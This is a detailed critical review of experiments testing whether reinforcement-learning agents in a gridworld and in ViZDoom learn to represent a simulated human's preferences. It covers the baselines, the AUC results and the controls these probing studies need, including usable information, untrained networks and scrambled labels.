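The other two methods also use about 20,000 unlabelled examples, which take no human effort to collect because the agent produces them as it plays. Dimensionality reduction replaces the activations with a much shorter list of numbers that preserves their main patterns. Principal component analysis, one of the techniques Wichers names, keeps the directions in which the activations vary most. A neural network or the single-neuron method then works from the shorter list, which leaves less to work out from the same 50 labels. Clustering sorts the activations into groups of similar cases and gives each group the majority label of its labelled members. Wichers reports poor early results from clustering but gives no figures.

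### What each baseline is for

A high score from a classifier trained on the agent's activations is weak evidence by itself that the agent represents the preference, because the classifier may have computed the preference from other information in the activations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which looks for plans inside an agent that pushes boxes, uses a baseline for this reason, and Wichers used four baselines.

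One baseline was an environment predictor, a convolutional neural network trained on the image. If it had matched the activation predictor, a classifier could have learned the preference equally well from the image and the same few labels, without the trained agent.

Another classifier received only the apple agent's three Q-values, one for each action. Most situations in which the human is angry are bad for the agent, so a classifier might detect anger just from a drop in expected reward. In that case the agent would represent how well it is doing, but perhaps nothing specific about the human. The Q-values also depend on other things, such as the number of steps left, because a long episode is worth more than a short one whatever the human's mood.

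For the third baseline, Wichers trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them, and gave the compressed version to the classifier. An autoencoder learns from pictures without any reward, so its score indicates whether compression alone makes the preference easier to extract. Wichers tuned it until a person could count the apples in the reconstructed images, trained it from four starting points, and reported the best result. A bad score would therefore be unlikely to be due to apples lost in compression or an unlucky run.

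The fourth was the *no-stake agent*, which trained in the version of the apple world where the human's thefts did not reduce its reward. It still learns to recognise useful objects on the screen. If the activation predictor had succeeded only because any trained network contains useful features, the no-stake agent's activations should have worked just as well.

### The results

Wichers's results, as average AUC, were as follows. A dash marks combinations that Wichers did not evaluate or that made no sense.

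| Input to the predictor | Neural network | Best single value | Reduced, then neural network | Reduced, then best single value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| Image | 0.80 | – | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Q-values | 0.79 | 0.63 | – | – |
| Activations of the no-stake agent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Image, no-stake agent's world | 0.78 | – | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoder | 0.60 | – | – | – |

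The activations did better than every other input by at least 0.13. The agent computes them from the image, so the image must contain the same information, and their advantage over it has to do with learning from few labels.

The classifier trained on the Q-values scored 0.79, which is 0.14 lower than the one trained on the activations. This gap counts against the idea that the agent represents only its own prospects. Each Q-value is a weighted sum of the activations, so the activations contain at least as much information. But with 50 labels, a classifier can learn much more easily from three numbers than from a whole layer, so the Q-values scored lower despite having an advantage.

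A single neuron gave an AUC of 0.88, higher than any of the other inputs did. Wichers concluded that the network represents most of the information about the human's preference in one neuron. The score doesn't show this, because an AUC doesn't measure a share of information. The neuron ranks about 12% of pairs wrongly, compared with 7% for the network using all the activations.

Reducing the activations hardly changed their score, so the information about the human is among the main patterns in them. The same reduction lowered the image's score almost to chance, probably because much of the variation between pictures comes from the random colours, which are unrelated to the human.

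The autoencoder's score of 0.60 is weak evidence against Wentworth's view that learning to predict the world is enough. Its compressed images preserved the apples but did not make the human's condition easy to read. However, an autoencoder only reproduces the image it has just received. A network trained to predict the next few frames would have been a much better test, because it would have had to anticipate the human's anger.

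When the human's reaction affected the agent's reward, the activation predictor beat the environment predictor by 0.13. The two predictors differed by only 0.01 for the no-stake agent, whose reward did not depend on the human's reaction. The no-stake agent's activations still contained some information about the human, since the activation predictor's score of 0.79 is far above chance, but that information was no easier to extract from the activations than from the environment. If the two agents' data are comparable, the first agent learned about the human because the human's anger reduced its reward.

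### What the label records

Whether the data are comparable depends on the label, which applies both when the human is angry and when the fence has scared the human away. It is reasonable to say that the human doesn't have what it wants in either case. But the fence scares the human only if the agent has turned it on, so the second case partly reflects the agent's own behaviour. A classifier could score well on those cases by detecting that the agent has recently used the fence.

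The two conditions also call for different behaviour. When the human is angry, the agent should have the fence on. Once the fence has scared the human away, the agent can go back to collecting apples for the moment. A neuron that signals "turn on the fence now" would respond only to the first condition. Yet one neuron distinguished cases meeting either condition from all others with an AUC of 0.88. Either one condition was rare in the data, or the neuron responded to something common to both. A large pile of apples is an obvious candidate, because the human gets angry only after the agent has taken too many.

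A smaller problem is timing. The agent needs to predict when the human will become angry, but the label for the step just before that is still 1. An agent that predicted the change perfectly would treat the last calm step much like an angry one, which would lower the classifier's score. This probably reduced the score for activations somewhat.

The more serious problem is in comparing the two agents. An agent that plays well turns on the fence just in time, so most of its angry humans soon become scared. The study used the four agents with the highest reward, which are probably the best at this. The no-stake agent gains nothing from the fence and loses reward for every step the fence is on, so a well-trained one should almost never use it. Nearly all its negative cases would then be angry humans. The paper doesn't report how many cases of each kind either agent produced.

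Matiisen and colleagues ran into a related problem when their agents developed favourite landmarks. In the episodes where the three agents covered all three landmarks, one agent ended at the same landmark 99% of the time, so a classifier could predict its goal by always giving the same answer. They reshuffled the agents' order in every episode to remove these habits before measuring anything. A constant answer gets only a chance-level AUC, but the AUC does change when an agent's habits change the kinds of cases in the data.

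The size of this effect is easy to work out. An AUC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative case. If a fraction p of the negative cases are angry humans and the rest are scared ones, then

AUC = p · AUC(angry) + (1 − p) · AUC(scared),

where each term on the right compares the positive cases with one kind of negative case. The same predictor can therefore get a higher or lower total when only p changes.

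### How far the image baseline answers this

Wichers anticipated a version of this objection. The environment predictor scored 0.80 on data from the ordinary agent and 0.78 on data from the no-stake agent, so Wichers concludes that the two datasets are equally difficult.

The environment predictor's score barely moved, which answers the worry that the no-stake agent produced too few content humans for a classifier to learn from. That agent has no reason to stop taking apples, so a classifier with 50 examples might have seen only a handful of positive cases. Such a shortage should have hurt the environment predictor too.

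It doesn't answer the worry about the mix of negative cases, because two tasks can be equally hard for a classifier that sees pixels but not for one that sees activations. Suppose a quarter of the ordinary agent's negative cases are angry humans and three quarters are scared ones, while all of the no-stake agent's are angry. The first two columns of figures below are invented, and the last two are calculated with the formula.

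| Predictor | AUC on angry humans | AUC on scared humans | Total for the ordinary agent | Total for the no-stake agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From activations | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| From the image | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.78 |

All four totals match the published results. But in this scenario, anger is hardly easier to detect from the ordinary agent's activations than from the image, and no easier than from the no-stake agent's activations. The entire advantage comes from humans that the fence has already scared away.

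The paper gives no evidence that the data looked like this, and the scenario works only if scared humans are far easier to detect from activations than from pixels. This is plausible, because the agent's best action changes abruptly after a scare, so training pushes the network to separate those states clearly. More moderate figures would explain only part of the gap, and the rest would be a real difference in what the agents learned about anger. We can't tell from the published averages how large each part is.

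Two easy checks would help. Wichers could have reported separate scores for angry and scared humans. Because the two worlds differ only in the agent's reward, both networks could also have processed the same images. Each predictor would then have faced the same mix of cases, and any remaining difference would have come from the networks.

### Four agents, one small world

The paper reports averages without any measure of spread. For a single run with 500 validation examples, split evenly between the two classes, sampling error alone gives an AUC near 0.80 a standard error of about 0.02. The 0.02 difference between the two image scores could therefore easily be sampling error, but the gap between 0.93 and 0.80 is much too large for that. The 0.93 is an average over four agents, and readers can't tell whether all four scored close to it or one scored much lower.

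The simulated world is also limited, with one kind of human that has one grievance and one way of acting on it. Wichers argued that it mirrors the real world because the agent has to understand whether the human is content or angry to do well, but it mirrors the real world only in that respect. The paper's introduction nevertheless presents the result as evidence about agents in the real world, which is a large extrapolation from a simulation drawn as stripes. Its closing plans are more cautious and include testing the method in more complex environments and using the predictor as a reward function, which was not part of the experiment.

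No independent group appears to have repeated the apple experiment. The closest later work by other researchers is *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues, 2025), which found that agents in a cooking game represented their partners' skills best when they could decide which task the partner worked on. That study used different agents and a different game, and it examined how fast partners made soup rather than what they preferred. The only published rerun in the apple gridworld is in *Extraction of human preferences*, by a team that included Wichers, and it found a much smaller advantage over the environment predictor.

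## Repeating the test in the gridworld and in Doom

Wichers, Volpato, Jurić and Raja began their follow-up study at AI Safety Camp in 2020 and published it on 24 August 2021 as *Extraction of human preferences*. In the apple gridworld, the AUC of their best predictor built on the agent was only 0.02 higher than that of the environment predictor. In a new world based on the video game *Doom*, the two predictors tied.

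The team wanted to confirm Wichers's result in more environments and with more ways of using what the agent had learned. In each world they first trained an agent on a reward unrelated to satisfying the human. They then trained each predictor on 50 labelled examples, scored it on 500 others and averaged the results of ten runs.

### New layers on top of the agent's network

One method, called agent fine-tuning, keeps part of the trained agent's network and adds new layers on top. The new layers receive the agent's activations and learn from the labels to predict whether the preference is satisfied.

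It is unclear which weights changed. Fine-tuning usually means adjusting the weights a network already has, and the team writes that it trained the whole model, old layers and new. But the team also describes the agent's hidden states as the model's input features, which suggests that the agent's own weights stayed fixed. If so, this is an activation predictor like the one Wichers used. Otherwise, the 50 labels could have reshaped the agent's layers, and the score would measure how good a starting point those layers are. They might be quite a good starting point even if the agent had learned to recognise apples but nothing about the human.

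How much of the agent's network the team kept also matters, but they don't report it. If they kept only the first layer, the predictor would be almost an ordinary image classifier and would probably score about as well as one, even if the agent had learned nothing about the human.

### Reduced activations

In another method, the team compressed the agent's activations before training a predictor on them. This followed *Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton et al., 2020), which studied an agent that plays *CoinRun*, a game where the player dodges enemies and traps to reach a coin. Jacob Hilton advised the team.

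Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand frames of the game through the agent's network and arranged the activations of one layer in a large table A. Each row of A is one position in one frame. Each column is a channel, a group of units that look for the same pattern at every position. They then used non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates A as the product of two smaller tables,

A ≈ B · C,

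where no entry in B or C is negative. Each row of C is a recurring mixture of channels, and B records how strongly each mixture is present at each position. Because the entries can't be negative, mixtures can only add to one another and never cancel out, which tends to produce mixtures that stand for separate things. In the CoinRun agent, some of them responded to coins, some to buzzsaws and some to the edges of boxes.

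This compression keeps the patterns that account for most of the activity in the layer. If the human's anger produces only a faint pattern, the compression may discard it, and more labelling would not recover it.

### Searching the agent for a subnetwork

The team's remaining method builds a predictor out of the agent's own weights, so the result is an extracted predictor. The method searches for connections in the agent's network to switch off so that the remaining network predicts the preference. The team adapted it from *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues, 2019).

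The algorithm gives every connection a score and never changes its weight. To make a prediction, it uses only the connections with the highest scores in each layer, for example the top 75%. It then compares the prediction with the label and adjusts all the scores, including those of the connections it left out:

s ← s − α · (∂L/∂I) · w · Z.

Here s is the connection's score, w is its weight, Z is the output of the sending unit, I is the total input of the receiving unit, L is the prediction error and α is the step size. A connection's score goes up if it would have pushed the receiving unit in the direction that reduces the error.

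Suppose a unit has three incoming connections and the algorithm keeps the best two. Let α = 0.1 and ∂L/∂I = −1, which means the error falls as the unit's input rises.

| Connection | Signal, w · Z | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| B | −1 × 1 = −1 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| C | 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

At first the algorithm uses A and B, whose signals add up to 0. After the update it uses A and C, and the unit's input rises to 1.6, although all three weights stay the same.

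Ramanujan and colleagues developed this search for use on untrained networks. In a large network with random weights, they found a subnetwork that recognised objects in photographs as accurately as a somewhat larger trained network. They attribute this to the large number of subnetworks. If each has a tiny chance q of working well, the chance that none of S subnetworks does is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows.

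A good subnetwork is therefore not enough to show that the agent learned the preference, because an untrained network can contain one too. The obvious control is to run the same search, with the same 50 labels, on an untrained copy of the agent's network. The team reports no such control, though this matters less because their subnetworks scored poorly.

The poor scores are hard to interpret as well, because 50 labels do little to narrow the search. A single unit with 256 inputs has more than 10^60 possible selections of 75% of its connections, while 50 examples can be labelled in only about 10^15 ways, so many selections may fit the labels by chance. The search was also short. In Doom, the team trained for at most 100 passes through the examples in batches of 32, or about 200 updates, compared with about 39,000 in Ramanujan and colleagues' experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled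 pictures.

With so few updates, the result depends heavily on the starting scores. If these are random, the search begins by switching off a random quarter or half of the agent's connections, which could destroy the knowledge it is meant to find. *Ex uno plures* (2021) uses the same algorithm to split a trained network into several subnetworks. It instead bases each starting score on the connection's trained weight, scaled by the largest weight in the layer, so the strongest connections survive at the start. The AI Safety Camp team doesn't say how they chose their starting scores.

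### The gridworld scores

The environment predictor was again a convolutional network trained on images of the world. The team's results in the gridworld were:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| New layers on the agent's network | 0.91 |
| Environment predictor | 0.89 |
| Reduced activations | 0.82 |
| Subnetwork with 75% of the agent's weights | 0.73 |

The team counts the 0.91 as an improvement on the baseline, but the difference is small and they published no error bars. The other two methods did clearly worse than ignoring the agent.

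The compressed activations scored 0.09 below the agent's network with new layers. This is surprising, because compression lowered Wichers's score by only 0.01 in 2020. The relevant pattern may have been weaker in these agents, or this form of compression may have suited it less well. The new layers might also have had an unfair advantage if the team let training on the labels change the agent's own weights.

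The agent's advantage has shrunk since 2020 mainly because the baseline environment predictor, which never used the agent's network, improved. Wichers's activation predictor had scored 0.93 and the environment predictor 0.80, a gap of 0.13. In the team's study, the agent-based predictor scored 0.02 lower and the environment predictor 0.09 higher.

### What can explain the better baseline

The amount of data can't explain the difference of 0.09, because both studies used 50 training examples, 500 validation examples and ten runs. The difference is also much larger than the error expected from scoring on 500 examples. The agent's knowledge can't have helped directly either, because the environment predictor doesn't use the agent's activations. The agent could affect it only by visiting different states, and so changing which pictures the predictor had to classify.

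The team writes that they used Wichers's gridworld, but *Extraction of human preferences* describes different rules. In the 2020 paper, the agent raises the electric fence to keep the human away from its apples. In the 2021 post, the human switches on the fence after the agent has collected too many apples, and the fence gives the agent a negative reward. Wichers worked on both studies, so the team may have changed the rules deliberately, or the post may describe the same world incorrectly.

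If the human really controlled the fence, the agent had to stop collecting apples before it reached the human's limit, which the post gives as the human's preference, rather than time a defence. The label probably became simpler too. In 2020, the negative cases included both angry humans and humans that the fence had scared away. A human who switches on its own fence has no reason to be scared by it, so the label could be a comparison between the number of apples and the limit. That would be easier to learn from pictures, especially if the limit was always the same.

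The new rules would also make examples of an angry human scarce, because an agent that has learned to stop in time hardly ever makes the human angry. If the human were angry in 5% of the states the agent visits, a random sample of 50 would contain two or three such states on average, and about one sample in thirteen would contain none. The team doesn't report how many examples had each label, or whether it took extra examples from a less careful agent.

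If the rules and labels did not change, the most likely explanation is a better environment predictor. The team trained for up to 500 passes through the data, stopping early when the score no longer improved, and may have chosen a better network or better settings. In that case, much of the gap that Wichers reported in 2020 would have come from a weak baseline. That would seriously undermine the original result, whereas a change of rules would only make the two studies hard to compare. Running the 2021 environment predictor on data collected and labelled under the 2020 rules would show which explanation is right. The team published its code, but apparently nobody has run this test.

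### From the gridworld to Doom

*Doom* is a first-person shooter, in which the player sees a three-dimensional world through the eyes of an armed character. ViZDoom is a research version that a program plays using the screen image as input. Researchers can design their own maps, write the rules for what happens in them, and decide what earns reward and what ends an episode (Wydmuch, Kempka and Jaśkowski, 2018, *ViZDoom Competitions*).

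ViZDoom suits this kind of experiment because an experimenter can use it to collect many situations and label them automatically. It can list every object on the screen with its name, position, orientation and direction of movement. In its synchronous mode, in which the game waits for the agent to act, it is fully deterministic. It can also draw up to 7,000 low-resolution frames per second on one processor thread.

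Doom's images are harder to interpret than the gridworld's, though, both for the agent and for any classifier. The gridworld shows everything at once in a flat picture made of stripes. In Doom's first-person view, a character looks larger as it comes closer, and it can be hidden behind another character or leave the screen.

The team's scene had three actors: the agent, an infected marine and a simulated human that looked like one of the game's monsters. The agent could move left or right and fire its weapon. The label recorded whether the simulated human was attacking the agent or the marine.

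| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| New layers on the agent's network | 0.82 |
| Environment predictor | 0.82 |
| Subnetwork with 50% of the agent's weights | 0.75 |

The team reports no score for reduced activations in Doom. To choose settings, they ran their tuning procedure 60 times.

### Is the monster's target a preference?

The program determines why a monster attacks, and that reason could be a preference. For example, the monster might want the infected marine dead and attack the agent only when the agent gets in its way. The team doesn't describe any such rule. Without one, the label describes only what the monster is doing, and nobody can say what it would have wanted if it weren't attacking anyone.

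In the apple world, the agent had to know that the human was *about* to get angry, whereas the Doom label describes an attack that has already begun. An attacking monster faces its target, so a classifier can often infer the label from the direction the monster faces. A label closer to a preference would record whether the monster is going to attack the agent within, say, the next 20 steps. The experimenter could compute it afterwards from a recording of the episode. To predict it, the agent would have to know what provokes the monster, and its experience might give it an advantage over a classifier trained on 50 pictures.

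The team doesn't report the agent's rewards, which determine whether it needed to know the monster's target. Suppose the agent earned points only for killing the monster and lost nothing when hit. Its best plan would be to line up a shot and fire, no matter whom the monster was attacking, so the preference would have no stake. Now suppose the agent loses 10 points when hit. It can always avoid a hit by stepping aside, but it then loses 1 point because the move spoils its aim. If the monster targets the agent half the time, an agent that steps aside only when it is the target loses 0.5 points on average. One that always steps aside loses 1 point, so the stake is 0.5 points. Both sets of rewards fit the published description of the scene.

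### How to read the tie

The team took the tie as a negative result. One explanation is that the label was too easy to read from the image for the agent to help. The simplest version of this explanation doesn't fit the scores very well, because the environment predictor reached only 0.82, less than in the gridworld. That score means it ranked 18% of pairs wrongly, which apparently left room for the agent to do better.

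But some of that room may not have existed. In many frames the monster might be off the screen, hidden or walking between attacks, and then a single picture doesn't show its target. Suppose the target is clear in a fraction v of the frames, a classifier reads all of those correctly, and it gives every other frame the same middling score. It goes wrong only when both frames in a pair are unclear, and such ties count as half. Its AUC is therefore

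1 − (1 − v)² / 2.

With v = 0.4, this is exactly 0.82. If only 40% of the frames showed the target, both predictors could have extracted all the target information in each image, and even an agent that understood the monster very well could have done better only by remembering earlier frames.

The experimenters could have tested this by giving the environment predictor thousands of labels instead of 50. If its score stayed near 0.82, the pictures probably contained little more information about the target. If its score rose towards 1, the pictures did contain the information but 50 labels were too few to find it, so the agent's knowledge should have helped.

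The agent may instead have learned about the target without these methods detecting it. The subnetwork's score is weak evidence either way, because the search can fail even when the information is available. In the gridworld, it reached only 0.73, while new layers on the agent's network reached 0.91. The new layers are a better test, but their success may depend on where the team attached them. Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in the third of their agent's five convolutional layers and had much more trouble interpreting the others. If the team attached the new layers at an unsuitable point, 50 labels might not have been enough to recover what the agent had learned.

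The agent may also have learned nothing useful about the target, either because the stake was zero and it had no reason to, or because training failed. An agent that never learned to avoid attacks would produce the same tie as one that had no need to avoid them. The team publishes no figures on how well the agent played, or on whether it moved differently when the monster attacked it.

The scene's lack of variety may have contributed. Hilton and colleagues suspect that agents develop interpretable features only if their training is varied enough. Agents trained on 100 levels of CoinRun completed nearly all of those levels but only 62–64% of new ones, and two researchers judged between 4% and 53% of the features they examined interpretable. With 100,000 training levels, the agents completed 99% of new levels, and the researchers judged 70–96% of the features interpretable. In a scene with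 three characters and three actions, an agent might likewise rely on a few memorised visual cues. This is only weak evidence, since Hilton and colleagues call their hypothesis "highly unproven" and a classifier may be able to use features that a person can't interpret.

The published scores are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. The team also reports no equivalent of Wichers's no-stake agent in either Doom or the gridworld, so even if the agent-based predictor had performed better in Doom, that would not have shown that the monster's effect on the agent's reward was the cause.

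### Why the team stopped

The team concluded that, with little labelled data, methods that use what the agent has learned did no better in Doom than a classifier trained on images. They saw no significant improvement on Wichers's earlier work and decided the research no longer looked promising.

This was a reasonable decision for their practical aim, which was to build a better reward from a small number of human labels. If a classifier trained on images does equally well with the same labels, there is no point in training an agent first and then taking its network apart, whatever the reason for the tie.

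The Doom result is much weaker evidence on whether agents learn preferences by default. It comes from one scene, with a questionable label and unknown rewards. Jurić says that Wichers and Volpato had tried many set-ups in ViZDoom. The post presents its Doom scores as coming from the "first experiment" there. Readers can't tell whether the other set-ups gave similar results, or whether the team measured them the same way.

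After the Doom results, the team also dropped its costly and unstable *StarCraft II* environment, without publishing any predictor scores from it.

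## Comparing the predictors fairly

Wichers was encouraged by a gap between the predictors at 50 labels, while the AI Safety Camp team gave up after a tie at the same number. Interpreting either result requires knowing what besides the agent's knowledge can cause a gap or a tie, and how large a gap can arise by chance.

### What each pattern of scores would mean

The full comparison is between the environment predictor, the activation predictor and the extracted predictor, which needs labels only to select part of the agent.

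With unlimited labels and large enough classifiers, the environment predictor would do at least as well as any predictor that uses the agent's activations, because it could compute those activations by running the agent's network on the image. Similarly, the best classifier on a whole layer does at least as well as the best single neuron in that layer, because it can use that neuron alone.

With 50 labels this order can reverse, because a predictor with less to learn makes fewer mistakes. Picking one neuron out of 256 takes only 8 bits, since 2⁸ = 256. A linear classifier on the same layer has 257 parameters to fit, and a convolutional network on the image usually has many thousands.

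| Scores with few labels | Likely meaning | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| Activations well above environment, extracted close behind | Training made the preference easy to read, and a small part of the agent carries most of it | Any network of this design would give the same scores |
| Activations well above environment, extracted low | The preference is easy to read but spread over many units | The search for the right part failed |
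| Activations and environment level, both near 1 | The preference is too easy for the agent to help | The picture gives the answer away |
| Activations and environment level, both middling | The agent learned nothing useful about the preference | The picture doesn't show the answer, or the experimenter probed the wrong layer |
| Activations below environment | The agent discarded the information because its actions don't depend on it | The layer has too many units for so few labels |
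| Extracted above activations | The activation predictor overfitted its 50 examples | The experimenter scored the extracted part on the labels used to choose it |

Wichers's scores fit the top row, and the Doom scores fit the row where both predictors do moderately well. The later gridworld scores don't fit any row well, because the agent's network with new layers did only slightly better than the environment predictor, while the extracted subnetwork did much worse than both.

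### Why activations can't hold more information than the image

The *data-processing inequality* is the general form of the argument that the environment predictor can't lose. It concerns mutual information, written I(X; Y), which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state it for any function t:

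I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y).

In the apple world, X is the image, Y is whether the human is content, and t is the part of the agent's network that turns the image into activations. The activations therefore can't contain more information about the human than the image does. If a predictor trained on the activations has a higher AUC than one trained on the image, this shows only that the information in the activations is easier to learn from a few labels.

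This holds even though the agent has practised for a very long time and the environment predictor has seen 50 labelled pictures. What the agent learned from practice is now in its weights, and so in the function t. It helps to interpret a picture, as a codebook helps to interpret a secret message, but it adds nothing to the picture itself. Xu and colleagues give a similar example, in which encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, even if nobody can decrypt them.

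Mutual information is thus the wrong measure for this comparison. As Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) point out in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, it always ranks the raw data at least as high as any representation computed from it.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that depends on who is doing the predicting. They begin with a family V of permitted predictors, such as all linear classifiers. Each predictor f gives a probability for every possible answer, and its penalty on a case is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the correct one. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any member of V can reach, or at least approach, when it sees X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the same quantity for predictors that see nothing. The *usable information* from X to Y is the difference:

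I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

For example, suppose a human's yard has two spots, each independently holding a basket half the time. The human is content when there is exactly one basket. Let V contain the linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and turn it into a probability.

| Left spot | Right spot | Content? | A neuron that detects "exactly one" |
|---|---|---|---|
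| empty | empty | no | 0 |
| empty | basket | yes | 1 |
| basket | empty | yes | 1 |
| basket | basket | no | 0 |

A linear classifier given the two spots can do no better than predict 50% every time, because a second basket reverses the effect of the first and a weighted sum can't express that. Its average penalty is 1 bit, the same as for a predictor with no input, so the usable information is zero. If an agent has learned the neuron in the last column, a linear classifier on that neuron can get its penalty arbitrarily close to zero, so the usable information is 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit in both cases. Computation can create usable information, though not mutual information, and an agent that learns a preference by default would have created usable information in this way.

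The result depends on the choice of V. If V also includes networks as large as the agent's own, one of them is the agent's layers with a linear classifier on top, so the activations lose their advantage over the image. An experimenter can therefore produce a gap by using a weak classifier on the image.

A low score from a linear classifier is also only weak evidence that the information is absent. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes whether information is present from whether a linear probe can decode it, and cites a study in which a non-linear probe recovered the grammatical structure of sentences more accurately than linear probes.

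The definition also uses the best member of V, and training on 50 labels may not come close to finding it. The definition explains how activations can have an advantage, but the AUC at 50 labels also depends on how quickly each classifier learns.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional form of usable information, which measures what one source adds to what another already provides. In the apple world, the experimenter would train one predictor on the image alone and another on the image and the activations together, and credit the agent with the improvement. This suits the practical aim better than the usual comparison of activations against the image, since anyone who has the agent's activations can still use the image.

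### Agents with memory

The data-processing inequality applies only if X contains everything the activations depend on. For an agent with memory, X must include the whole history of the episode, not just the current frame.

Suppose the human in the apple world has a limit of 4 or 8 apples and wears a hat that reveals it, but only at the first step. When the agent holds between 4 and 7 apples, the human is angry if its limit is 4 and content if it is 8, and the current frame doesn't show which limit it has. On these frames, an environment predictor that is given only the current frame has an AUC of 0.5. If the agent remembers the hat, the activation predictor could have an AUC of 1. The difference would come entirely from the environment predictor not being given the first frame.

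The environment predictor should therefore receive every frame the agent has seen since the episode began, plus the agent's past actions and rewards if the agent's network receives them. If the activation predictor still does better, memory has helped in the same way as any other computation, by storing the one relevant frame in a form that the predictor can learn to use from 50 labels.

Memory also lets an agent keep track of time. Apples pile up as an episode goes on, so a predictor given only the number of steps elapsed can predict fairly well when the human will be angry. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), which tests whether models that watch videos represent having seen enough to answer a question, requires its probes to beat a predictor based only on elapsed time. It would be easy to add the same baseline to the apple world. Wichers's agent saw the number of steps *left*, which is a less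 reliable measure of elapsed time because episodes varied in length.

### An untrained copy of the network

A predictor that uses a network's activations can reach an AUC well above 0.5 even if the network's weights are random. High AUCs from activations are nonetheless often compared with 0.5, the score for random guessing. Each unit in a random layer computes an arbitrary mixture of its inputs, and hundreds of these mixtures together preserve most of the information in an image. A convolutional network also applies the same small filters across the whole image, even before training.

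*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the pictures. The paper runs a similar test on BERT, a language model, with all its weights set at random. A simple probe of the model's activations on 300 sentences from film reviews still predicted, to some extent, whether the sentiment was positive. The paper recommends comparing a trained network with a randomised one of the same design, and warns that some effects are large compared with chance but not compared with the randomised network.

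A network trained on reward has already failed this test. A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2025), in *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, studied a network that builds molecules step by step and is rewarded for drug-likeness, a score calculated from a molecule's properties. Linear classifiers could read eleven properties, including drug-likeness, from its activations, but they did essentially as well on an untrained network of the same design. For drug-likeness, the classifiers' scores on the two networks were within 0.005 of each other. Finding drug-likeness in the trained network's activations was therefore no evidence that training had put it there, even though the reward depended directly on it. The network's input includes the molecule's atoms, which probably makes such properties easier to read than a human's mood is from pixels, but finding out how much easier requires running the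 untrained control.

The 2021 gridworld result has neither an untrained copy nor a no-stake agent as a control. If the team had put its new layers on an untrained copy and still reached 0.91, the agent's experience would have contributed nothing to the score. Wichers reports no score for an untrained copy either, but the no-stake agent is a stricter control because it also controls for what any agent would learn by training in the same world.

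The dead-salmon paper also suggests intermediate controls, such as randomising only some of the layers or using a copy saved partway through training. In the apple world, a copy saved after the agent learned to collect apples but before it learned to use the fence would show which skill made anger readable.

### Scrambled labels

The classifier may also learn the task itself instead of reading information already present in the agent's activations. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studies this problem using probes that predict parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. In its control task, every word in the vocabulary gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it appears. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. A probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy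 on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform equally well on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have memorised almost any set of tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is little evidence about ELMo. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, is a popular way to limit such probes, but it did not reliably help. Smaller hidden layers did help, as did using fewer training examples for part-of-speech tagging.

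The simplest way to scramble labels in the apple world would be to shuffle them among all the states. A classifier can't predict shuffled labels on new states, so a sound experiment gives an AUC of about 0.5 for any agent. *Have I Seen Enough?* makes the same point about one of its own controls, which is exactly 0.5 by construction and only verifies that the set-up works. Such a check can still reveal errors. If an experimenter stopped training when the validation score peaked and then reported that peak, shuffled labels would score a few hundredths above 0.5.

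A control closer to Hewitt and Liang's needs a feature that recurs across states, as words recur across sentences, and the number of apples is the natural choice. The experimenter tosses a coin for each possible number and labels every state accordingly, so that states with 3 apples might all be labelled "content" and states with 4 "angry". If a classifier learns these labels from 50 examples, it can read the apple count and attach arbitrary labels to it, so its score on the real preference may also come from the count.

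*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adds a control that would be even more useful here. It probes internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning to predict whether transplanting them will succeed. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by recognising only how early a state comes. The paper therefore also trains probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position. Probes trained on the real labels beat these by an average of 0.284 AUC in one model and 0.263 in another. An apple experiment could shuffle labels among states with the same number of apples. If a predictor trained on the real labels did no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, it would have learned to count apples but nothing about the individual human's limit.

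*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks because random tags don't resemble language. In English, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best solution is memorisation. The coin-toss table has a similar flaw, because "fewer than 8 apples" is a simpler rule than a random table and easier to learn from any input. Selectivity should therefore be compared between inputs, such as the activations of the trained agent and those of its untrained copy, rather than treated as a score in its own right.

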